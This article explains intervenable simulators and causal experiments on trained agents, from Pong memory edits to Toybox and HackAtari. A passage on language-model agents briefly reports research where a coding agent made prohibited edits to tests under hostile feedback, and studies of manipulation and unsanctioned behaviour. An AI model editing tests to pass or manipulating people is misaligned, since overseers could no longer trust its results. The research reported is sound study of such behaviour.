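# Simulators with settable hidden state for controlled experiments on artificial agents

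## What it means to set a simulator's hidden state

A simulator is a program that computes a small artificial world one moment at a time, such as an old video game, a robot arm over a table of blocks, or a stretch of road with traffic. Researchers train artificial agents in simulators because they can run millions of moves with few resources, and they often test agents there too. Each simulator keeps a set of variables from which it computes what happens next and what the agent receives. These variables are called the latent state, and the agent may have no direct access to them. They include the position of the ball in the table-tennis game Pong, and the mass of each block in CausalWorld, a simulator of robot manipulation.

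An intervenable simulator lets an experimenter read the latent state, change it in the middle of a run, and continue the run from the changed values. The experimenter can then study an agent much as a laboratory psychologist studies a subject, by altering one feature of the situation, keeping the rest the same, and seeing whether the behavior changes.

### The loop of agent and environment

An agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the environment updates itself and sends the next observation and a reward, a single number. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues built this loop around an emulator, a program that imitates the Atari 2600 game console closely enough to run its original games. The actions were joystick moves, the observations were pictures of the screen,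 and the reward was the change in the score. One complete run of a game, from start to end, is an episode.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy is usually a neural network, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to raise the expected sum of rewards, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives as the agent's goal.

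The network of Mnih and colleagues took the screen as input and estimated, for each available action, the reward still to come if the agent took that action. The agent acted at random at first and later did so one time in ten, so that it also tried moves it currently rated as poor. Otherwise it took the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusted the weights to bring each estimate closer to the reward that followed plus the highest estimate for the next moment. After ten million frames, the network outscored an expert human player on three of seven games. The training procedure uses the score but not the reason for a move, and it does not explicitly refer to balls, paddles or bricks.

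The network also never received the emulator's internal state, which is normal. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the environment's state is generally private, and that the agent has to work from observations and rewards.

### One frame of Pong

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the emulator-based test bed of the same name (ALE), describes an Atari frame as 160 pixels wide and 210 high, with a 7-bit color code for each pixel, or about 235,000 bits in total. The console's working memory is 128 bytes, or 1,024 bits. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) describe the full state of a game as those 128 bytes plus a set of registers and timers. The console computes every frame deterministically from this state and keeps no separate copy of the screen. In Pong, for example, a few stored numbers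 determine the ball's position and motion, and the console draws a small square at that position.

The screen does not show a game's full state. A single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, which is why Mnih and colleagues gave their network the last four frames. Many games also draw some objects only on alternate frames, so a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be missing from the screen while its position is still in memory. *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games* (2021) points out that even the 128 bytes of memory omit part of the state in games played with a paddle knob, because they do not contain the knob's current position.

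Suppose an experimenter wants to know how an agent would respond if the ball were ten pixels higher. The experimenter can edit the frame before it reaches the agent, redrawing the ball ten pixels higher, or change the ball's stored position and let the console draw the frame. Both methods can produce the same picture, pixel for pixel, but their effects differ from the next step onward. After an edit to the frame, the memory still holds the old position, so the game computes the next position from it and the ball reappears on its original path. The edited frame can affect the game only if it leads the agent to move its paddle differently. If the experimenter changes the stored position instead, the game computes the ball's later path and bounces, and eventually the score, from the new value.

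(Moving the ball is not perfectly clean either. An agent that receives four frames at a time will for a moment have old frames mixed with new ones, and in that mixture the ball jumps in a way it never does in play. An experimenter can let a few steps pass before measuring anything.)

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) use this contrast to criticize saliency maps, which are heat maps of the screen regions that most affect a network's output. Researchers often use these maps to explain an agent's behavior. One common way to make them is to repaint the picture by blurring or masking patches, then record how the output changes. Atrey and colleagues object that the repainted picture may be one that no state of the game would produce, and that the network's response to it may mean little. Repainting can show whether the output depends on certain pixels, but it is a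 poor guide to whether the agent has learned anything about the ball.

They sort the possible manipulations by what each one disturbs:

- A *distortion* changes pixels and leaves the game state alone.
- A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the game state but keeps the concept under study intact, as when an experimenter mirrors the wall of bricks in the game Breakout to see whether a gap in it still has the same effect.
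- A *fat-hand* intervention changes the game state and, by accident, something else that the experimenter meant to hold still. Their example is teleporting the player to a new position, which also changes the player's distance from everything on the board.

Write access to a simulator's hidden state does not prevent fat-handed interventions, which change variables other than their target. It only lets the experimenter detect those extra changes by comparing the state before and after the intervention.

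### An intervention as a replaced equation

Causal theory has an exact notation for moving the ball in Pong, as opposed to repainting it. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and a random term for everything the model omits. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) applies these models to agents in simulators. Three variables are enough for a single moment of Pong: the ball's height B, the height of the opponent's paddle E, and the agent's action A.

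```
B = f_B(U_B)
E = f_E(B, U_E)
A = f_A(B, E, U_A)
```

The U terms stand for earlier play and chance. The second equation belongs to the game's own program, in which the opponent follows the ball. The third is the trained policy, and its form is what the experimenter would like to know: A could depend on B, on E or on both. An intervention, written do(E = 30), deletes the equation for E and puts a constant in its place:

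```
B = f_B(U_B)
E = 30
A = f_A(B, E, U_A)
```

The ball no longer influences the opponent's paddle, and the other two equations are unchanged. If the agent's action changes as the experimenter sets E to 30, then 60, then 90 with the ball in the same place, the policy responds to the opponent. Selecting moments of ordinary play when E was 30 is a different operation. In those moments the ball was usually near 30 too, because the opponent had followed it.

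Over time the equations repeat at every step. For the environment, Déletang and colleagues write them with a world state w, an observation o, the agent's action a and a random seed ω:

```
w_t = W(w_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, ω)
o_t = O(w_t, ω)
```

Moving the ball replaces the first equation, and repainting it replaces the second. A repainted ball returns to its path because the first equation computes the next world state from the current world state and the action, not from the observation. Fixing ω makes the whole run deterministic, provided the agent draws its random choices from the same seed. If two runs then differ in one intervention, any other difference between them results from that intervention. Each replacement lasts for one step, after which the game's own rule applies again, so the experimenter has to rewrite a paddle's position at every step to hold it still for a whole rally.

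The equations also explain an oddity in Pong reported in *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024). The console keeps the height of the opponent's paddle at two memory addresses, 21 and 50, and an experimenter can't tell which one affects play just by reading them. If the experimenter writes a new value to address 50, the program overwrites it at the next step without using it. Writing a new value to address 21 changes how the opponent plays. Address 50, like a painted pixel, is an effect of the paddle's position and causes nothing further.

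### Four degrees of access

Experimenters have control over simulators in very different amounts, and four degrees are worth keeping apart.

*Choosing a seed* fixes the program's pseudo-random choices. The same seed gives the same run, and a new seed gives a different one, but the experimenter can't choose how it differs. Procgen, a suite of 16 games presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), relies heavily on seeds. It builds every level from a number that determines the layout, how the objects look, and where and when enemies appear. The number identifies the level but doesn't describe it, so levels 7 and 8 may be very similar or completely different.

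*Choosing settings at the start of an episode* lets the experimenter control named quantities, such as a difficulty level or the number of lanes in a road-crossing game.

*Reading state* means looking up the true values during play. An experimenter can then sort an agent's successes and failures by those values, but only for the situations that came up.

*Writing state in the middle of an episode* means pausing a run, changing a variable and resuming. Only this degree of control lets the experimenter apply do(E = 30) at a chosen moment.

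Gymnasium, the standard programming interface for such environments, supports the first two. According to the Farama Foundation's reference page, *Env*, the command that starts an episode accepts a seed and a set of options. Whoever builds an environment can choose to make hidden variables readable by including them in a dictionary of extra information returned at each step. The interface has no general command for writing hidden state.

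| System | Seed | Settings at the start | Reading state | Writing state mid-episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari emulator (ALE) | yes | game modes and difficulties | 128 unlabeled bytes | restores saved states; other changes need added tools |
| Procgen | level number | easy or hard | no labeled access | reloads saved games only |
| C-Procgen | level number | over 200 parameters | settings of the current episode | settings change only between episodes |
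| Toybox (intervenable) | yes | named variables | named variables | named variables |

The emulator is the hardest of these to classify. Its seed matters less than one might expect, because the games are deterministic and ALE adds the randomness from outside. By default, ALE ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats the previous action (Farama Foundation, *Environment Specifications*). The emulator's memory can be read, but only as raw bytes that have to be decoded. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023), in *OCAtari*, found games that pack an object's orientation, offset and type into a single byte. To decode the memory, they let people and programs play, tracked the objects on the screen by color and looked for bytes that varied with them. They also changed bytes one at a time and watched how the picture changed. When they wrote the paper, they had covered 44 games.

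ALE could always save and restore a game, but only to a state that play had already produced. In *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) presented rewritten Atari games and said, fairly at the time, that ALE did not support their tests, all of which resume play from a state the experimenter has modified. OCAtari has since added a command that writes to the emulator's memory, and HackAtari builds altered games on the same principle. An emulator with these additions is intervenable only for the variables whose addresses someone has found and checked.

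Procedural generators sit lower on the scale than their variety suggests. Procgen can produce almost unlimited levels, but an experimenter cannot use it to produce the same level with one more lane of traffic. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023), in *C-Procgen*, show levels from Procgen's easy mode that are harder than levels from its hard mode. They modified the source code to expose Procgen's hidden settings, which reduced its speed by about 10 percent. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already argued that relying purely on procedural generation in an environment limits the precision of research done on it, and recommended combining generation with factors that the experimenter controls. C-Procgen comes close to that recommendation, but its settings apply to whole episodes, so an experimenter cannot use them to move an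 enemy halfway through a level.

With write access, an experimenter can also create situations that cannot arise through play. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) use the term unreachable states for valid states that no policy could bring about from the normal starting positions. Because an agent could never have encountered such a state, it cannot have memorized what to do there.

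To get this control, Tosch and colleagues had to write their own versions of Atari games, because the source code of the originals is not available. They finished three, while ALE supports 60. A rewritten game may differ from the original in ways that affect the agent, and a world simple enough for someone to label every variable may have little in common with the places where people want to use agents. How much more can an experimenter learn about an agent by setting the state of its world than by watching it, and how much fidelity, realism and variety of tasks must the experimenter give up to do so?

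## Why watching an agent succeed does not show what it responds to

An agent that collects its reward in nearly every run may be responding to the reward, or to something that always accompanied the reward in training. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, and it stops working when it no longer accompanies the reward. Déletang and colleagues at DeepMind designed small experiments to find out which cue an agent uses. They use gridworlds, flat boards on which an agent moves one tile at a time. Their simulator can rewind a run, reseed it, or change its state and let it continue. They treat each agent as a black box, meaning that the analyst doesn't know how it was trained or what its network computes.

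### A maze with two kinds of floor

In the main experiment, an agent walks up a corridor to a crossing and turns left or right. A reward pill lies at one end of the crossing, and the run finishes when the agent reaches either end. The floor is sand or grass. In the ordinary mazes, the pill is always on the left when the floor is sand and on the right when it is grass.

Agent A trained only on those two mazes, while agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and side. In ordinary mazes both find the pill about 99 percent of the time, so an observer can't tell them apart by their success rates.

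The experimenters then picked one of the ordinary mazes at random and tossed a coin, in effect, to decide whether to move the pill to the other end. They also intervened on the floor in the same way. These are the resulting probabilities, estimated from 1,000 runs:

| Situation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pill seen on the left, agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Pill seen on the right, agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
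| Experimenter puts pill left, agent goes left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Experimenter puts pill right, agent goes right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Experimenter lays grass, agent goes left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Experimenter lays sand, agent goes right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Moving the pill makes no difference to B's success and roughly halves A's. Changing the floor almost completely determines where A goes, and B ignores it. (The last two rows have A going left on grass, though the paper's text pairs grass with the right. One of the two must have its labels swapped. The argument is the same either way.)

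### The runs that observation never supplies

The trouble with the ordinary mazes is confounding: two variables move together because something else sets them both. Here the program that builds the maze chooses the floor and the pill's side as a pair. Write T for the end the agent chooses, R for the pill's side, F for the floor and l for left. Watching and intervening then give two different averages:

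```
P(T=l | R=l)     = Σ_f P(T=l | F=f, R=l) · P(F=f | R=l)
P(T=l | do(R=l)) = Σ_f P(T=l | F=f, R=l) · P(F=f)
```

The two lines differ only in the last factor. The first weights each floor by how often it occurs when the pill is on the left. The second, called the adjustment formula, weights each floor by how often it occurs overall, because an experimenter who moves the pill does not change the floor.

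In the ordinary mazes, a pill on the left always comes with sand. The grass term in the first line therefore has a weight of zero, and the sand term alone gives 0.996. In the second line the grass term gets about half the weight, but nobody knows how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left and the floor is grass. A million more ordinary runs would not contain one such case. Statisticians call the missing condition positivity. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) states it for experiments on agents as the requirement that every assignment an evaluation needs must have a probability above zero in the relevant situations.

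Software can easily hide the gap. Déletang and colleagues estimated their probabilities with a flat prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts. For a combination with no runs at all, this gives exactly one half. An analyst who fed only ordinary runs into the adjustment formula would get about 0.75 for both agents, which is far too high for A and far too low for B. (The prior probably also explains why 0.996 turns up so often in the paper. A perfect record over 250 runs comes out as 251/252.)

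The published figures also allow a reader to work out what A does in the mazes it never trained on. Let q be the share of runs with the floor that normally accompanies a left pill. Let x be A's success rate when the pill is on the left and the floor is the wrong one, and y the same for a pill on the right:

```
0.536 = 0.996·q + x·(1 − q)
0.473 = 0.987·(1 − q) + y·q
```

If the floors were split exactly evenly (q = 0.5), y would be about −0.04, which is impossible, so the split must have been slightly uneven. For x and y both to be at least zero, q must lie between about 0.521 and 0.538, an ordinary result for 1,000 random draws. Throughout that range, x and y are below 0.04, so Agent A reaches the pill in at most about 4 percent of the mazes where floor and pill disagree.

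When the two cues disagree, A goes to the end without the pill almost every time. Its overall success rate of about one half doesn't show this and might look like guessing, but an agent that guessed whenever the cues disagreed would have scored about 0.75 overall.

The result does not show which rule agent A follows. "Turn left on sand" and "turn left unless the floor is grass" predict the same behavior in all of these mazes, and telling them apart would require a third kind of floor. More generally, two goals can produce the same behavior in training and different behavior elsewhere, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. An intervention removes one such ambiguity at a time, so others may remain.

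### Memory, and places the tests never covered

Another maze tests whether an agent remembers. A tile at the start of a wide corridor shows which end holds the reward, and the agent can see only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight when it has to turn. An agent whose network has no memory layer still finishes at the correct end about 98 percent of the time. It can do this by moving toward the wall on the correct side as soon as it sees the cue and then following that wall, so that its position stores the answer. An agent with a memory layer takes the same path, so the paths don't show which agent has memory.

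Near the end of the corridor, the experimenters pushed each agent across to the opposite wall. The agent with memory still reached the correct end with probability 0.996. For the agent without memory, this probability dropped to 0.107 after a grass cue and 0.004 after a sand cue.

This test needs write access in the middle of an episode, because the agent must first see the cue and then end up beside the wrong wall. An agent that fails may not lack memory, since it could remember the cue and follow the nearest wall anyway, but this network's design rules that out.

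The reward-location test takes place in a square room. One agent trained with the reward anywhere in the room, the other with the reward only in the southern quadrant. When the reward stayed in the south during testing, they succeeded with probabilities of 0.988 and 0.965. When the experimenters moved the reward around the room, the broadly trained agent stayed at 0.985 or above everywhere, while the agent trained only in the south scored 0.986 in the south, 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north.

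Déletang and colleagues read the decline as partial generalization that weakens with distance from the south. Distance can't fully explain the decline, because east and west are equally far from the south but differ by 20 points. The problem with the original test is that it left out three quarters of the room, not that it had a confounder. An experimenter could fix this by controlling where the reward starts.

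### A leader, an imitator and a door

In the leader-imitator test, an analyst cannot work out which agent leads by watching, however long they watch. A blue agent and a red agent each step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random, and the other copies it except for a random step 10 percent of the time. The pattern of joint movement is the same whichever agent leads, so the probability that blue leads stays at 0.500.

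The experimenters broke the symmetry by forcing red to step left. If blue is the leader, it still goes right half the time. If blue is the imitator, it follows red and seldom goes right. Suppose that it fails to match about one time in ten. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities that blue leads:

```
blue goes right:  0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83
blue goes left:   0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.36
```

The published estimates are 0.823 and 0.361. They fit a mismatch rate of one in ten, although strictly the rate should be one in twenty, because a random step would match by luck half the time. If blue follows a single forced step, that is weak evidence against blue leading, but repeated trials strengthen it. If blue followed five forced steps in a row, the probability that blue leads would fall to about 5 percent.

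In the key-door test, a reward lies behind a door, which is open in some runs and closed in others, and a key lies somewhere in the room. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, agent B only with closed ones. Both collect the reward in about 98 or 99 percent of runs. When the door is closed, both pick up the key with probability 0.998. When it is open, B still picks up the key with probability 0.996, but A does so with probability 0.513. The state of the door therefore affects whether A takes the key, while B takes it regardless.

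Taking the key affects whether A gets the reward, but ordinary runs don't show this. In those runs, A succeeds with probability 0.974 when it has the key and 0.989 when it doesn't. The two rates are close because A almost never goes without the key unless the door is open. When the experimenters intervened to keep A from taking the key, its probability of success fell to 0.497.

To measure the whole chain, Déletang and colleagues combined the two links, from door to key and from key to reward, and got an effect of 0.234 for A and 0.001 for B. A succeeds in 99.5 percent of runs with the door open, so 0.234 is not its failure rate in those runs. The calculation uses the average loss of reward from a missing key, even though a missing key doesn't reduce the reward when the door is open. The drop from 0.998 to 0.513 is the more direct evidence.

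The paper's abstract also claims that observation alone could answer none of its questions. That is too strong for the link between door and key, because the environment already sets the door at random. An observer with read access who sorted ordinary runs by the state of the door would have found the same difference between A and B without intervening.

### What the analyst has to supply

All of these experiments depend on someone thinking of the right variable, though it is easier to discover a problem this way than to explain it. An analyst who knows that the task is about the pill can move the pill and learn that A doesn't follow it, without suspecting the floor at all. To find out what A does follow, the analyst has to guess that the floor matters. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that the floor was easy to spot and that this won't hold in general. They describe the work as labor-intensive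 and see no clear way to automate it.

*Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021) automated part of the job and tested its method on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a game called Doors. The researchers still had to write the classifiers that turned images of these games into statements the method could use, so they chose its vocabulary in advance.

With language models, the variable an experiment needs to change can be a single word. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the model Gemma received a tabloid headline about a television star who "gave the crew more than expected" and wrote a story about secret charity. Replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity from the story. An AI investigator predicted that this swap wouldn't matter, so it would have had no reason to try it, even though doing so is easy.

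The small worlds and the choice of agents also limit the results. Déletang and colleagues trained most of their pairs of agents to differ in exactly the respect that the test would reveal. This is a sensible way to check a method, because the right answer is known, but it can't show how often agents trained for other purposes rely on shortcuts. The researchers say they kept the examples simple for clarity and that the methods carry over to complex cases "under appropriate experimental controls". None of the six experiments tests this claim, including the one left out here, on what an agent would have done if a different gate had been open. The paper also gives no confidence intervals. For the maze this hardly matters, since chance would move A's figures by a few points and the gap between A and B is more than 45 points.

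### Experiments on larger agents

Researchers have since applied the same logic to agents built on language models. Two studies of shopping agents closely resemble the maze experiment, though neither cites Déletang and colleagues. In a real shop, a product's position, badges, price and rating are likely to be related. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop and randomized these features across 500 scenarios for each type of product. They estimated that an "Overall Pick" badge would raise a product's chance of selection from 10 percent to 24.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1 and 42.6 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such findings can quickly become outdated. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row when it moved from its preview version to its official release.

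In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between two products in more than 80,000 trials. Llama 4 Maverick favored the cheaper product by 30 percentage points in ordinary pairs and by 93 points in pairs selected for equal ratings. When the researchers also made the prices equal, the preference for the originally cheaper product disappeared. The model was responding to the price itself, not to something that usually goes with a low price, but differences in ratings had masked much of the effect in ordinary pairs.

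Cherep and colleagues alter web pages before the agent sees them but leave the shop's underlying state unchanged, which is closer to repainting the ball in Pong than to moving it. The difference is small for a single choice between two products, but it would matter in a longer task if the shop still charged the original price. They also concede that forcing a choice between two items makes their experiments somewhat less realistic.

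Other studies vary the circumstances in which a model might misbehave. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) crosses three factors (how the instructions frame the goal, how large the reward is, and how useful manipulation would be) in six environments. *Propensity Inference* (2026) uses 11 environments and measures how the rate of unsanctioned behavior changes with factors such as a conflict between the model's goal and people's goals, the amount of irrelevant material, or the date. It avoids the word "misaligned" because a change in behavior often has explanations other than a difference in values. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that experiments on behavior can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under assumptions that language-model agents are unlikely to meet, such as full observability and perfect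 generalization to new environments.

Sawarni and colleagues intervene in the middle of a run, as in the push across the corridor. In one experiment, a customer-service agent proposes actions such as canceling an order, and they randomize whether a reviewer checks each proposal first. With enough runs, they can estimate how a review at one point changes the final outcome without rewinding any run. In a coding experiment, they randomized hostile feedback and estimated that it made prohibited edits to the tests more likely in some situations, including when the agent had nearly finished and the tests contradicted each other. Their interventions change what happens to the agent's proposals or what feedback it receives. They don't change the customer's account or the contents of the order halfway through, which would be closer to moving the pill.

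## How experimenters gained control of Atari games

Déletang and colleagues could move the pill because they had built the maze. Researchers who train agents on Atari games have only the games' finished machine code. *The Arcade Learning Environment* explains that ALE runs on top of Stella, an open-source emulator. Stella executes the code one instruction at a time and does not represent balls or bricks as objects.

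Writing a new game would avoid the problem, but a researcher who designs a game for an experiment may unintentionally shape it to suit the method under test. Professional developers made the Atari games for people to play, and researchers can compare new findings with more than a decade of published results on them. Several groups have therefore tried to gain control of the existing games, some by rewriting them and others by changing the console's memory while the original program ran.

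### Three games rewritten in Rust

Toybox, which Tosch and colleagues first presented at a workshop in 2018, contains versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders written in Rust. Each game keeps its data in two structures. *Config* holds what normally stays the same throughout an episode, such as the kind of enemies in the game. *State* holds what may change between frames, such as the ball's position. To intervene, the experimenter pauses the game, exports the state as named variables, edits a value, and resumes. The experimenter can do all of this from Python without recompiling the game. Tosch and colleagues report in their longer 2019 paper that each of their experiments took fewer than 200 lines of code.

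The rewritten games also ran faster. On a laptop, Toybox produced about 230,000 frames of Breakout per second, compared with 52,000 for ALE. The figures were 250,000 and 61,000 for Amidar, and 120,000 and 55,000 for Space Invaders. The difference was smaller in practice, because both systems lost about 95 percent of their speed when they ran through Gym, the Python interface that training programs used at the time. Breakout then ran at 7,200 frames per second in Toybox and 3,400 in ALE.

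### Launch angles and unfinished tunnels

The Breakout experiments tested agents trained for 10 million or 50 million steps with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Each condition had 30 trials, and in each trial the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of human play.

One experiment launched the ball at 72 angles, spaced 5 degrees apart, many of which the agents had not encountered at the start of a game in training. No agent could score from a horizontal launch, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounces from side to side forever. From every other angle, the agent with more training cleared the whole level in at least one of its 30 trials. It had more trouble with vertical launches, where it sometimes kept hitting the ball straight up the center of the board with the exact middle of the paddle and made no progress.

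The other experiment addressed a well-known claim about tunneling, a strategy in which a player knocks a hole through one column of bricks. This can trap the ball above the wall, where it destroys many bricks quickly. Mnih and colleagues had speculated in a 2015 paper that their agent learned this strategy. Tosch and colleagues took each brick in turn, removed all the others in its column, and measured how long the agent took to hit the remaining brick. An agent that looks for tunnels should quickly finish one anywhere on the board.

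The median times ranged from 17 steps to 400. The agent with more training quickly hit the bricks in one central column and was a little slower in the next column to the left and in part of the upper left. It took about equally long everywhere else. The agent with less training favored the right side. Both agents sent the ball to their usual places regardless of where the bricks were. Tosch and colleagues rejected the tunneling hypothesis.

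That conclusion applies to these two agents, neither of which was the one Mnih and colleagues had described. It is also compatible with the weaker claim that an agent that always aims at the central column will eventually open a tunnel there and benefit from it. The experiment is evidence only against the idea that the agent notices an almost finished tunnel elsewhere and aims for it.

### Enemies that follow a table

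Amidar resembles Pac-Man. The player has to cover a grid of passages while enemies patrol it. To find out whether an agent avoids enemies, an experimenter might put one around the next corner. This doesn't work if the enemy follows a lookup table, and Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the game that Amidar's enemies probably do. The difference lies in the rule for the enemy's next position:

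```
ordinary rule:  enemy_t = enemy_{t-1} + velocity
lookup table:   enemy_t = table[t]
```

Under the ordinary rule, an enemy continues from wherever the experimenter puts it. When the table sets its movement, the enemy jumps back to its loop one step later, because its current position doesn't affect its next one. The position is only an output, much like memory address 50 in Pong. To send the enemies somewhere else, the experimenter has to replace the rule that moves them.

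Toybox allows this, because Config specifies how each enemy moves. Tosch and colleagues compared four rules:

- The enemy follows the table, as it did in training.
- The enemy moves diagonally and reverses direction at the edges of the board, which is how many players believe the original enemies behave.
- The enemy turns at random at every junction.
- The enemy turns at random until it has the player in its line of sight, then gives chase.

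The experimenters ran each rule with the enemies in their usual starting places and with them crowded around the player. They ran every combination with and without the jump button, which lets the player get past an enemy.

Crowding the player did less harm than Tosch and colleagues expected, because the agent used up its jumps at the start to escape. Without jumps, the agent performed about as well as before from the usual starting places, but when crowded it died quickly under every rule except the table. The researchers took this as a sign that agents memorize enemies' paths more than they learn to avoid enemies.

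I'd weigh the parts of this result differently.

The table condition is hard to interpret because a crowd of table-driven enemies may disperse as each returns to its loop, whether or not the agent knows the paths. The quick deaths under the other rules are informative only if a competent player could have escaped, and that would need a separate test.

In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire under three shields. Tosch and colleagues left all three in place, removed all three, or left just one, and recorded the agent's score and where it spent its time. The agent stayed in the same places in every condition. This may be due more to the game than to the agent. Even random moves do fairly well in Toybox's version, so an agent gains little by learning to hide.

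### Checking claims based on saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test what other researchers had inferred from saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used these maps as evidence about an agent. Those 11 papers made 46 claims. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to refute, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

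Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim in a fixed form: object X is salient, so the agent has learned concept Y, which produces behavior Z. An experimenter can then change the object in the game state and compare the result with the prediction. They tested three claims this way, using agents trained on Breakout and Amidar.

In Breakout, they shifted the wall of bricks sideways, including a tunnel that the maps had highlighted. If the maps highlighted the tunnel because it was a tunnel, the highlighting should have moved with it and stayed about as strong. Instead, it grew weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the highlighting still depended on where things were on the screen. They concede that an experimenter could have made these particular changes by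 editing pixels.

The Amidar maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player's own figure, possibly because Amidar is deterministic, so an agent can use the score to look up its next move. The experimenters changed the score in four ways: they reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at the same intervals, froze it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's total reward changed each time, usually because it died early, and the damage was clearest when the score jumped around. Yet the maps stayed much the same. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in highlighting never exceeded 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to this agent, but they gave almost no indication of which changes to it would do harm.

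The third claim was that the agent pays more attention to nearby enemies, as the maps appeared to show. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, one of the five enemies showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and highlighting, and another showed a weak correlation in the opposite direction. When the experimenters moved the enemies closer and farther away, all five correlations were within 0.07 of zero. This test also works on a table-driven enemy, because the experimenter can compute the map before the enemy jumps back.

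### Changing memory while the original game runs

Toybox still has only three games, and its repository lists only the old Python versions 3.6 and 3.7 as confirmed. Experimenters can instead keep the original program and change bytes in the emulator's memory, but they need to know what each byte means.

Hobbyists had already worked out part of this by turning the machine code on cartridges back into readable instructions (disassembly) and adding comments. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used these commented instructions to label 308 variables in 22 games, from 5 in Pitfall to 41 in Asteroids. They wanted to measure how much of a game's state a neural network captures, so they only needed to read the variables.

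Knowing the address of a variable is often not enough to work out an object's position. In Kangaroo, the memory stores the player's height as a category, not a coordinate. In River Raid, an object's position is the sum of a grid point and an offset. OCAtari does these calculations and returns a list of objects with their types, positions, sizes and colors. Delfosse and colleagues found that this was about 50 times faster, on average, than locating the objects in the picture.

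HackAtari uses the same knowledge to write to memory. Its changes can run after every step or at the start of an episode, and it can also replace the reward. In the road-crossing game Freeway, bytes 77 to 86 hold the colors of the cars, and writing 0 to all of them turns every car black. Delfosse and colleagues describe how writing the same number to bytes 33 to 43 gives the cars the same speed, so that they drive in columns.

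Freezing the opponent in Pong takes more work. Because the original opponent follows the ball, an agent can track the opponent's paddle instead. The experimenter wants to break this link while the ball is on its way to the agent, but still let the opponent return the agent's shots. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, first found the byte that controls the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is moving toward the agent. The edit then amounts to this:

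```
after every step:
    if ball_speed_x > 0:
        enemy_y = previous_enemy_y     # cancel the opponent's move
    else:
        previous_enemy_y = enemy_y     # let it move, and remember where it is
```

The edit keeps the opponent still from the moment it hits the ball until the agent hits the ball back. In causal notation, this is do(E = e), where e is the height of the opponent's paddle when it last touched the ball. The ball's path stays the same, so an agent that tracks the ball still has the information it needs.

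By 2025, HackAtari offered more than 224 variations of over 33 games, up from 50 variations of 16 games a year earlier. The edits add almost nothing to the running time, but they can only change what is in the console's working memory. The mazes in Pac-Man and the ladders in Kangaroo are not stored there, so an experimenter can't redraw them. HackAtari can put Ms. Pac-Man in a different maze only by switching to another level already in the game. It also can't rewrite the program's rules, although it can undo their results after each step. Many of its variations therefore remove something, such as the monkeys in Kangaroo or the barrels in Donkey Kong. This suits Delfosse and colleagues, who want to test agents on games that are easier for people than the originals.

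### More than 45 games for graphics processors

The 2025 paper called memory editing "the only practical method" for changing these games. By October 2026, several of the same researchers had rewritten more than 45 of them, with help from students in a practical course. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) uses JAX, a programming library that compiles Python code for graphics processors, which can run thousands of copies of a game at once.

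Games can be made to run faster without being rewritten. *Octax* (2025) presents an emulator, also written in JAX, for CHIP-8, a simple 1970s system for small games. It loads the original game files into 4 kilobytes of simulated memory and runs them on a graphics processor. But an experimenter who wants to move a ball in one of these games still has to find out which bytes hold its position.

In JAXtari, each game is a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, the observation and the reward. The state is an object with named fields, such as the players' positions, the ball's velocity and the score. It also contains the key that determines future random events. The function doesn't modify the old state, so an experimenter can change any field between two calls.

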